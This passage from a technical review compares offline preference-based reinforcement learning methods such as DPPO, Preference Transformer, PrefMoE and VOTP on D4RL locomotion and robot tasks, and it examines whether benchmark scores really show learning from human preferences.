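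Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. On the hopper's medium-replay data, even large numbers of scripted labels were ineffective for all their baselines, so they used human labels there. This may be partly because the upright bonus cancels out, so the program ranks segments almost entirely by speed, and a hopper that lunges forward just before falling can rank higher. A person told to value balance would probably rank it lower.

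Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made scripted teachers less perfect. Their benchmark has six teachers, each with at most one departure from perfect judgement:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both totals are below a threshold |
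| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |

The myopic teacher puts 88% of the weight on the last 20 steps of a 100-step segment, so a stumble early in the segment would hardly affect its judgement.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms that learn in the simulator instead of from fixed recordings. One was a version of Christiano and colleagues' method, and the other was PEBBLE, which first explores without a task so that early comparisons show more varied behaviour. They tested both on a walker, a four-legged robot and two robot-arm tasks. The score was the policy's return divided by the return of a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over the middle half of the results from ten runs.

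Both algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did badly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On the four-legged robot, the equal and skip teachers led to better policies than the oracle. This may be because the oracle has to choose a winner even when two segments are almost equally good, so its labels exaggerate small differences.

All six teachers judge by the true reward, however imperfectly. B-Pref therefore tests whether a method can cope with errors in judging a shared goal, but not whether it can learn from someone who wants a different gait.

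### DPPO's locomotion scores

The table gives An and colleagues' scores, with the standard deviation across the five training runs. PT stands for Preference Transformer. The first two columns of scores are for algorithms that were given the true rewards.

| Dataset | IQL, true reward | CQL, true reward | PT with IQL | PT with CQL | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 100.5 ± 1.4 | 84.1 ± 14.2 | 59.7 ± 25.8 | 49.1 ± 22.0 | 73.2 ± 4.7 |
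| Walker2d medium-replay | 74.8 ± 3.4 | 80.0 ± 3.4 | 43.3 ± 39.8 | 52.8 ± 7.2 | 50.9 ± 5.1 |
| Half-cheetah medium-replay | 44.3 ± 0.7 | 45.7 ± 0.6 | 42.3 ± 0.5 | 27.1 ± 17.7 | 40.8 ± 0.4 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 84.1 ± 24.1 | 103.7 ± 7.5 | 67.8 ± 32.3 | 89.2 ± 14.4 | 107.2 ± 5.2 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 107.5 ± 4.4 | 108.4 ± 0.3 | 109.8 ± 0.4 | 77.7 ± 1.2 | 108.6 ± 0.1 |
| Half-cheetah medium-expert | 85.2 ± 7.4 | 88.5 ± 9.7 | 83.6 ± 3.8 | 77.1 ± 0.9 | 92.6 ± 0.7 |
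| Medium-replay average | 73.2 | 69.9 | 48.4 | 43.0 | 55.0 |
| Medium-expert average | 92.3 | 100.2 | 87.1 | 81.3 | 102.8 |
| Overall average | 82.7 | 85.1 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 78.8 |

DPPO's overall average is 11 points above that of Preference Transformer with IQL and only 4 below that of IQL with the true rewards. Compared with true-reward IQL, DPPO is 10.5 points ahead on medium-expert, where half the data come from an expert, but 18.2 points behind on medium-replay, where good attempts are rare.

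DPPO's lead on medium-expert also depends on a weak hopper result for IQL, 84.1. In *CORL*, a library of offline algorithms, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) report 107.4 for IQL on the same dataset. Their three medium-expert scores for IQL average 104.6, slightly above DPPO's 102.8.

Most of DPPO's advantage over Preference Transformer with IQL comes from the two hopper datasets, which account for 52.9 points of the 66.8-point difference in total score. On three of the other four datasets, one of the two versions of Preference Transformer scored slightly higher than DPPO.

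DPPO was much more consistent, with a standard deviation of at most 5.2 on any dataset. On the walker's medium-replay data, Preference Transformer with IQL had a mean of 43.3 and a standard deviation of 39.8, so some runs probably learned to walk well and others hardly at all. Someone who can train only one policy might care more about consistency than about the average score. IQL was also erratic on the hopper's medium-expert data when it had the true rewards, so the learned reward isn't the only source of the variation.

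An and colleagues varied the number of labels on the two hopper datasets, and DPPO had the higher average with every number of labels. In this test, Preference Transformer with IQL, trained on 200 medium-replay labels, produced a hopper that stood still. A hopper that stays upright for 1,000 steps without moving earns a return of about 1,000, or a normalised score of about 31.

### Cloning scores for the same recordings

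An and colleagues' locomotion table has no row for cloning, even though they introduce DPPO by comparing it with a cloned policy. Tarasov and colleagues report scores for plain cloning and for cloning only the 10% of trajectories with the highest true return.

| Dataset | Plain clone | Top 10% clone | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 29.8 ± 2.1 | 70.4 ± 8.7 | 73.2 ± 4.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 21.8 ± 10.2 | 54.4 ± 6.3 | 50.9 ± 5.1 |
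| Half-cheetah medium-replay | 35.7 ± 2.3 | 23.6 ± 7.0 | 40.8 ± 0.4 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 52.3 ± 4.0 | 111.2 ± 1.0 | 107.2 ± 5.2 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 99.0 ± 16.0 | 108.7 ± 0.3 | 108.6 ± 0.1 |
| Half-cheetah medium-expert | 56.0 ± 7.4 | 90.1 ± 2.5 | 92.6 ± 0.7 |
| Average | 49.1 | 76.4 | 78.8 |

The protocols are similar. Tarasov and colleagues used four seeds instead of five, and both groups trained for a million updates and ran each policy ten times. The cloning scores are for version 2 of the datasets. An and colleagues don't give a version, but Luu and colleagues used Kim and colleagues' hopper labels with version 2, so the data are probably the same.

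DPPO scores almost 30 points more than the plain clone but only 2.4 more than the filtered one. That lead comes entirely from half-cheetah's medium-replay dataset, which has only 202 recordings, so the filter leaves about 20 to learn from. On the other five datasets, the filtered clone averages 86.9 and DPPO 86.5.

Filtering by true return requires the reward of every recording, whereas DPPO had at most 500 comparisons, so matching the filtered clone is an achievement. But the comparison also shows that a policy can reach DPPO's average score by copying the best recordings, without being trained to avoid the bad ones. A fairer test would clone the trajectories that a preference model ranks highest, but An and colleagues did not run it on locomotion.

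*IDQL* (2023) reports a higher score for filtered cloning. In its results, filtered cloning totals 666.2 across nine locomotion datasets, compared with 692.4 for IQL and 698.5 for CQL. Subtracting the scores for the three medium datasets leaves filtered cloning with an average of about 81 on the six datasets above, which is higher than DPPO's. A gap of 2.4 points between methods from different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one method is better.

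In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) suggest why filtering does so well. They observe that simple methods related to cloning work well on D4RL's locomotion tasks but do very badly on datasets where the learner has to combine parts of different attempts.

### The robot hand and the kitchen

An and colleagues compared DPPO with filtered cloning on two harder kinds of task, one in which a robot hand manipulates a pen and another in which a robot arm works in a kitchen. Their name for this baseline suggests that they used Preference Transformer's learned rewards to choose the top 10%.

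| Tasks | Filtered clone | PT with IQL | IQL, true reward | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 28.4 | 48.0 | 52.6 | 75.7 |
| Kitchen | 47.2 | 44.1 | 54.7 | 51.0 |

The pen result is less decisive than it looks, because plain cloning would have been a stronger competitor for DPPO than filtered cloning. In Tarasov and colleagues' tests on version 1 of the two pen datasets, plain cloning averaged 61.5 and filtered cloning only 36.8. Many of the pen recordings are human demonstrations, and throwing away nine tenths of them probably lowers the score more than copying the weaker ones does.

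An and colleagues also emphasise that DPPO beat methods that used the true rewards on the pen tasks. They suggest that value learning is difficult with the hand's 24-dimensional actions. But Tarasov and colleagues' version of IQL averaged 81.0 on these tasks, so the result may be due more to how well each group's IQL worked.

On the two kitchen datasets, DPPO scored an average of 3.8 points higher than filtered cloning. An and colleagues write that DPPO outperformed the cloning baselines on all tasks, but their table shows filtered cloning scoring higher on one of the kitchen datasets, 53.4 to 49.4.

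### The same method in different hands

Results on Kim and colleagues' human labels depend a lot on who implements a method. Hejna and Sadigh retrained a simple step-by-step reward model and ran IQL on its rewards. They tuned it carefully and also trained it on shorter pieces of the labelled segments. The table compares their version with Kim and colleagues' and with other methods on the hopper and the walker.

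| Method | Hopper medium-replay | Hopper medium-expert | Walker2d medium-replay | Walker2d medium-expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reward model, Kim's version | 11.6 | 57.8 | 72.1 | 108.3 | 62.4 |
| Simple reward model, Hejna and Sadigh's version | 70.2 | 103.0 | 68.8 | 109.1 | 87.8 |
| PT with IQL, Kim's version | 84.5 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 110.1 | 83.7 |
| PT with IQL, An's version | 59.7 | 67.8 | 43.3 | 109.8 | 70.2 |
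| Inverse Preference Learning | 73.6 | 74.5 | 59.9 | 108.5 | 79.1 |
| DPPO | 73.2 | 107.2 | 50.9 | 108.6 | 85.0 |

The simple reward model gained 25 points on average and overtook DPPO. Preference Transformer scored 13.5 points lower in An and colleagues' tests than in its designers' tests. The smaller label set for the walker's medium-replay data may explain part of that difference, but not the drop on the hopper. These results don't support the conclusion that learning directly from comparisons is generally better than learning a reward.

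Kang and colleagues found similar effects when they varied the settings of offline algorithms trained on the true rewards. Better settings raised one algorithm's total on the nine locomotion datasets by 34%, from 525.2 to 702.3. Removing a step that rescales the rewards lowered IQL's total by 17%. That step may matter more for learned rewards, which have no natural scale. Kang and colleagues also point out that some papers report the best score during training and others report the final score, so the papers' numbers are not directly comparable.

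### Methods from 2024 to 2026

*Flow to Better* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model to turn a worse trajectory into a better one, then clones the best trajectories the model generates. It used only 15 scripted labels per locomotion dataset. In the paper's comparison, Flow to Better averaged 85.5 on the six datasets, against 76.4 for Tarasov and colleagues' filtered clone. Three of the other four preference methods scored lower than the filtered clone, including Preference Transformer with 70.9 and Inverse Preference Learning with 52.3.

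The table also lists IQL's average with the true rewards as 90.3, but it should be 89.7. Zhang and colleagues seem to have mistakenly copied the score for half-cheetah's medium dataset into the entry for its medium-replay dataset.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses disagreement between labellers. Its reward model contains four smaller models, called experts, and another network sets each expert's weight for a given trajectory. This design is meant to let the experts learn different standards instead of averaging them. On the hopper's medium-replay data, one expert appeared to specialise in stability and another in forward progress.

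For locomotion, 100 crowdworkers labeled 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments. With IQL as the policy learner, Yuan and colleagues report an average of 84.3 for PrefMoE, 77.4 for the same model with a single expert and 60.7 for a simple reward model, but their six scores for PrefMoE average 83.5. PrefMoE's half-cheetah medium-replay score of 56.3 is surprisingly high, since IQL gets about 44 there with the true rewards and the best recording in the dataset would score about 42.

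Using several experts helped most when the labels were varied or wrong. Yuan and colleagues changed the number of labellers while keeping the number of pairs fixed. With 10 labellers, PrefMoE and the single-expert model did almost equally well, but with 100 the single-expert model fell behind. When they reversed an extra 30% of the labels, PrefMoE kept 88% of its score, compared with 74% for the single-expert model. PrefMoE still produces one policy for everyone, so it doesn't give each labeller the gait they prefer.

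Luu and colleagues' method, VOTP, needs very few labels. A video model trained on clips of people's everyday activities turns each segment into a vector. VOTP then matches unlabelled segments with labelled ones using optimal transport, which finds the closest overall matching between two sets. If an unlabelled pair resembles a labelled pair, VOTP gives it the same label. In the locomotion tests, VOTP started from 10 labelled pairs and used up to 10,000 pairs in total to train a reward model for IQL.

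On the four hopper and walker datasets, VOTP averaged 92.8, compared with 93.6 for IQL with the true rewards and 65.3 for a reward model trained on the 10 labels alone. A script produced the labels, except on the hopper's medium-replay data. A reward model with scripted labels for all the extra pairs averaged 92.4, so the labels VOTP inferred were about as useful as scripted ones. VOTP's advantage shrinks with more labels, because an ordinary reward model needed only about 50 to 100 to match the true rewards.

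Luu and colleagues also ran DPPO with the same 10 labels, and it averaged 58.7. This is consistent with the 85.0 in An and colleagues' tests, where DPPO had at least ten times as many labels, all from people.

The table below puts these results together for the hopper and the walker, the two robots that all the papers include.

| Method | Labels per dataset | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Average |
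|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | None | 25.8 | 75.6 | 50.7 |
| Top 10% clone | True returns | 62.4 | 109.9 | 86.2 |
| DPPO | 100–500, human | 62.1 | 107.9 | 85.0 |
| DPPO, Luu's version | 10, mostly scripted | 47.3 | 70.2 | 58.7 |
| Flow to Better | 15, scripted | 84.4 | 110.2 | 97.3 |
| PrefMoE | 2,000, crowdsourced | 82.5 | 98.0 | 90.2 |
| VOTP | 10, mostly scripted | 78.7 | 106.9 | 92.8 |

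Only scores from the same paper are strictly comparable, because the number and source of the labels differ between papers. For example, Flow to Better averages 97.3 in its designers' tests but 85.4 in Luu and colleagues'. Even so, the preference methods' lead over the filtered clone varies too much between the two kinds of dataset for differences in protocol to explain. On medium-expert, no preference method beats the clone by more than a fraction of a point. On medium-replay, the three newer methods beat it by 16 to 22 points, while DPPO only equals it. The newer methods can all go beyond the best recordings, either by generating improved trajectories or by using IQL to join parts of different attempts. The medium-replay scores are therefore more informative for comparing preference methods.

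Luu and colleagues also tested VOTP on a real robot arm, measuring task success. They recorded 50 demonstrations each of lifting a toy banana and opening a drawer, half of which failed. The plain clone succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts with the banana and 4 of 10 with the drawer. A reward model trained on 5 human labels for the banana and 10 for the drawer raised this to 5 of 10 on both tasks, and VOTP reached 8 with the banana and 7 with the drawer. The exact figures are uncertain with so few attempts, but a higher score here does mean the robot copied fewer of the recorded failures.

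## Whether locomotion scores measure learning from preferences

A locomotion score is less direct evidence than a robot arm's success rate, because it does not count how often the policy repeats recorded behaviour that people disliked. Anyone who concludes from a high score that a preference method avoided such behaviour relies on four claims:

1. The recordings contain unpreferred behaviour.
2. The preference labels identify it.
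3. The method used the labels to get its score.
4. A policy with a high score does not show the unpreferred behaviour.

The first two claims are reasonable for the medium-replay data. Most of the walker's recordings there end in a fall, and the hopper's labellers had instructions to favour balance. The other two are less certain. A policy might score well without useful labels, and it might also do so while behaving in a way that people dislike but the reward does not penalise.

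### Good scores from wrong rewards

Li and colleagues tested whether offline algorithms need correct rewards. They replaced the rewards in the 15 D4RL locomotion datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained five algorithms (IQL, CQL, the decision transformer, ATAC and PSPI) on the altered data. Each locomotion result is an average over ten training runs with 50 episodes each. They trained about 16,000 agents in total, including those for tuning and other tasks.

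The table gives normalised scores for ATAC and IQL, leaving out the random rewards.

| Dataset | Plain clone | ATAC, true | ATAC, zero | ATAC, negated | IQL, true | IQL, zero | IQL, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 57.4 | 53.1 | 63.0 |
| Walker2d medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 62.8 | 53.3 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 | 61.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
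| Walker2d medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 42.3 | 57.7 | 15.5 | 0.2 |
| Half-cheetah medium-replay | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 | 36.1 | 18.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 90.4 | 109.2 | 52.8 | 94.5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 72.7 | 111.0 | 106.2 | 70.7 |
| Half-cheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 94.8 | 56.5 | 37.9 |

On hopper's medium data, ATAC scored higher with every wrong reward than with the true one. On the walker's medium data, the wrong rewards lowered its score by 10 to 14 points, but it still beat behavior cloning. They lowered its score much more on medium-replay, and on half-cheetah ATAC with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning.

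ATAC with zero rewards averages 69.4 on the six datasets that An and colleagues used to test DPPO. In their tests with human labels, Preference Transformer with IQL averaged 67.8 and DPPO averaged 78.8. A method can therefore average about 70 without any information from rewards or labels.

For each dataset and type of reward, Li and colleagues chose the best of up to four ATAC settings by checking the true score in the simulator. Someone without the true reward could not tune ATAC this way and might get lower scores.

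### Staying within the recordings

Li and colleagues' explanation starts with pessimism, the assumption that actions missing from the recordings turn out badly. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward is in the dataset, right or wrong, subject to the constraint that the policy stays within the recorded states and actions. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

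The wrong-reward tests on hopper and the walker used data from which the steps where the robot falls had been removed. A path towards a fall therefore ends in a state with no recorded continuation. Suppose every reward is zero and the algorithm assigns a value of −10 to anything unrecorded. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action ten steps before the gap is worth −10 × 0.99^10, or about −9. An action that leads to continued walking is worth 0, so the policy keeps walking. A clone doesn't use these values, because it only copies the action recorded at each step.

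Survival leads to a high score only if the longer recordings are also the better ones. The hopper and the walker earn roughly 1 plus their speed at each step, so at similar speeds the return is proportional to the time before a fall. Hopper's medium data come close to this pattern. The medium-replay data come from many policies and include several ways to stay upright, one of which is standing still. Trained on these data with zero rewards, PSPI kept the hopper upright for all 1,000 steps but scored only 32.4, about the score for standing still. Half-cheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length is unrelated to their return.

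To measure how much a dataset helps in this way, Li and colleagues propose

estimated bias = J\* / max(J\* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0)

where J\* is an estimate of the best possible return and the other three are the returns after training on each wrong reward. With normalised scores and J\* set to 100, ATAC's lowest score of 91.5 on hopper's medium data gives 100/8.5, or about 12. The same calculation gives 3.7 for the walker's medium data, 1.9 for hopper's medium-replay data and 1.5 for half-cheetah's. The measure is infinite if even the worst of the three policies matches J\*.

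The bias can also work against the user. If the recordings that last longest show a gait people dislike, pessimistic training favours that gait. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the data with a different reward does not easily correct such a bias.

### Earlier tests with uninformative rewards

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had already asked which D4RL tasks can test a learned reward. They replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward. An earlier version of the paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), which An and colleagues cite, describes the same check. The table gives returns for advantage-weighted regression, averaged over three training runs.

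| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 0% |
| Hopper medium-expert | 623.0 | 615.8 | 587.3 | 1.2% |
| Half-cheetah medium-replay | 4,138.2 | 3,934.7 | 3,830.2 | 4.6% |
| Half-cheetah medium-expert | 669.9 | 401.7 | 560.5 | 11.4% |
| Half-cheetah random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | 20.0% |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 86.3% |

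Degradation is the gap between the true reward's score and the best uninformative baseline's score, divided by the gap between the true reward's score and the worst baseline's. A third baseline is apparently a policy of random actions. Shin and colleagues kept tasks with a degradation of about 20% or more. Of the hopper and half-cheetah datasets, only half-cheetah's random data qualified, and even there the true reward added only half a point on the normalised scale. The tasks did not include the walker.

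On hopper's medium-replay data, their own preference method reached 98.4% of the performance with the true reward, but a constant reward reached 108%. Without this check, the method's high score could be mistaken for evidence of successful reward learning.

However, a small gap between true and constant rewards can mean that the algorithm failed with both. Half-cheetah's medium-expert recordings have an average return of about 7,700, but the policy trained on the true reward scored only 670. On hopper's medium-replay data, the policy trained on the true reward did little better than standing still, while IQL scores 61 to 100 there. The test therefore does not rule out using these datasets to evaluate stronger algorithms.

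### How far the objection applies to preference methods

Preference papers often use medium-replay data, where wrong rewards do more harm. They also tend to use IQL, which gained much less from wrong rewards than ATAC did. With zero rewards, IQL's values and advantages are all zero, so every recorded action gets a weight of 1 and IQL reduces to plain behavior cloning. On hopper's medium-replay data, it scored 16.5 with zero rewards and 61.0 with the true reward.

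The results for random and negated rewards are harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues removed the falls but kept the true rewards, IQL's score on hopper's medium-replay data dropped from 61.0 to 6.1, so the missing falls may explain much of its failure with wrong rewards. Li and colleagues did not test a constant positive reward with the falls left in. Such a reward would favor staying upright, and a reward model that learned nothing from its labels could end up giving it, because comparisons do not determine the constant.

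*Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives further evidence that medium-replay scores depend on the reward. On hopper's medium-replay data, policies trained with two standard reward models scored about 2, while those trained with the true reward or either of the paper's own reward models scored about 95. On hopper's medium data, the standard models led to scores of 57, almost the same as the true reward's 59. A high medium-replay score is therefore better evidence of a useful reward than a high score on medium data.

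Medium-expert scores are more informative for some tasks than for others. On the walker's medium-expert data, IQL with zero rewards scored 106.2, so a preference method's score of 108 or 110 is almost no evidence that its labels helped. Half-cheetah's medium-expert data are a much better test, because IQL scored 94.8 with the true reward and 56.5 with zero rewards.

Lacking a value function does not guarantee that a method's score depends on its labels. DPPO learns no value function, so it has no values to be pessimistic about, and Li and colleagues' proof does not apply to it. But the decision transformer is not pessimistic either, and with zero rewards it scored 60.7 on hopper's medium-replay data, more than twice the clone's score. Pessimism therefore cannot fully explain high scores without informative rewards.

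If DPPO's labels were random, every segment would win about half its comparisons and the policy would move towards all segments equally, which amounts to cloning. In Li and colleagues' tests, plain cloning averages about 51 on the six datasets, 28 points below DPPO, so the labels probably account for much of DPPO's score. However, DPPO's unsquared distance favours the most common action, whereas cloning with squared error averages the actions, and this difference could raise DPPO's score without any help from the labels. A predictor trained on shuffled labels would also learn an arbitrary but consistent ranking rather than produce random labels. Retraining both the predictor and the policy on shuffled labels would show how much the real labels contribute, but An and colleagues do not report this test.

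Another option is to use datasets that algorithms cannot learn from when the rewards are random or constant. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the survival instinct as a reason to use such datasets, and tests DPPO and other methods on them.

### Reversing some of the labels

Recent preference papers come closest to a wrong-label test on locomotion when they reverse some of the labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reverses 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels that are not ties. Even at 40%, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones three to two if the original labels were right. Yuan and colleagues reversed up to 30%, on top of the disagreement already among their 100 labellers. Neither test shuffles the labels completely.

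These tests are meant to measure robustness to mistakes, so a small drop in score counts in a method's favour. But PrefMoE's small drop in Yuan and colleagues' test could mean either that it recovered the correct preferences from noisy labels or that much of its score never depended on the labels. Reversing half the labels at random would separate the two explanations, because the labels would then carry no information. A robust method should lose its advantage over cloning, while a method that barely uses the labels would keep most of its score.

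Reversing all the labels would be an even stricter test. A method that learns from the labels should then produce more of the behaviour that people originally disliked. If its behaviour hardly changes, something other than the labels must be producing it.

Another comparison suggests that policy scores can be poor evidence of preference learning. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares reward models that differ markedly in how well they predict preferences. Across 12 D4RL tasks, with five training runs each, the policies trained with these models performed similarly. The paper notes that earlier work on control and language models also found no consistent link between how well a reward model predicts preferences and how well the resulting policy performs.

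### A fast gait that people dislike

Even if a method uses its labels, a high score does not show that it avoided everything people dislike. Suppose a user wants a walker to move at 1.5 metres per second and dislikes anything much faster. A policy that holds that speed for 1,000 steps earns a total reward of about 2,500, a normalised score of about 54. A policy that ignores the user and runs like the expert, at nearly 4 metres per second, scores about 107, even though this user would prefer the slower one.

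Very different behaviour can also produce the same average score. DPPO's 50.9 on the walker's medium-replay data corresponds to a return of about 2,340. A walker could get that return by moving at 1.3 metres per second for the full 1,000 steps, or by running at 3.7 metres per second and falling halfway through. Reporting the average episode length, as Li and colleagues do, would help distinguish them.

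How much this matters depends on what the labellers wanted. The half-cheetah labellers put distance first, so a high score is reasonable evidence that the policy did what they wanted most, but much weaker evidence about whether it staggered.

The same problem affects tests of the reward model itself. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* uses the correlation between learned and true rewards as a proxy for how well the reward model follows the labels. This works if people want what the task rewards. A reward model that perfectly learned the preferences of someone who dislikes speed would correlate poorly with the true reward, perhaps even negatively.

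### Measuring avoidance directly

A more direct test is to count how often the intended behaviour occurs in new runs. Shin and colleagues did this for a cart with a pole attached, using 1,000 recordings of random actions, each 200 steps long. They trained separate policies to balance the pole, spin it clockwise and spin it anticlockwise, then counted the steps on which each policy did its task.

| Preferred behaviour | Steps per attempt in the recordings | Steps per attempt in new runs |
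|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Clockwise spinning | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Anticlockwise spinning | 72.1 | 190.4 |

These counts also show avoidance. The policy trained to spin the pole anticlockwise did so on 190 of 200 steps, leaving fewer than 10 for clockwise spinning, which took up 71 steps in the recordings. The balancing policy was less successful, spending 44% of its steps doing something other than balancing in view.

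Training on opposite preferences also controls for bias in the recordings. Policies trained on the same data spun mostly clockwise or mostly anticlockwise, depending on the preference, and a bias towards one direction could not explain both results. A similar test for the walker would use the same recordings to train one policy on a preference for a fast gait and another on a preference for a slow one.

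Shin and colleagues also marked an area in the middle of a maze that the user wanted the robot to avoid. After 25 comparisons, the policy took a longer route around it. The evidence is a picture of the paths, though, and counting how often the robot entered the area over many runs would strengthen it.

An and colleagues' experiments could have provided such a count for the walker. They ran 50 attempts per dataset, which would give 500 segments of 100 steps if the walker never fell. People could check these segments, and the clone's, for the unpreferred behaviour. If none of 500 independent segments showed it, the true rate would be below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But the segments would come from only five trained policies, so the uncertainty would be larger. The check needs new human judgements because DPPO's own predictor would share any mistakes the policy had learned from it.

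When the behaviour is hard to define, people can compare the finished policies. An and colleagues did this for a language model but not for their robots. For each of 300 randomly chosen prompts, three people voted between a reply from the original model and one from the trained model. The model trained with DPPO won the majority vote in 69.7% of these comparisons, and one trained with a standard reward-based method won in 66.7%. With 300 comparisons each, a difference of 3 points could easily be due to chance. The same procedure would work for short clips of a walker trained with DPPO and a clone, as long as the researchers chose the clips at random.

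If the unwanted behaviour breaks a clear limit, researchers can count violations and report them separately from return, as in the earlier tests with demonstrations labelled as bad. Li and colleagues did this on 16 navigation datasets, after removing every step that had a safety cost. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets, and the best specialised safety method for each dataset did so on seven. On one task where a car drives in circles, ATAC earned more reward than the specialised method, 0.66 against 0.60, but had about three times the cost.
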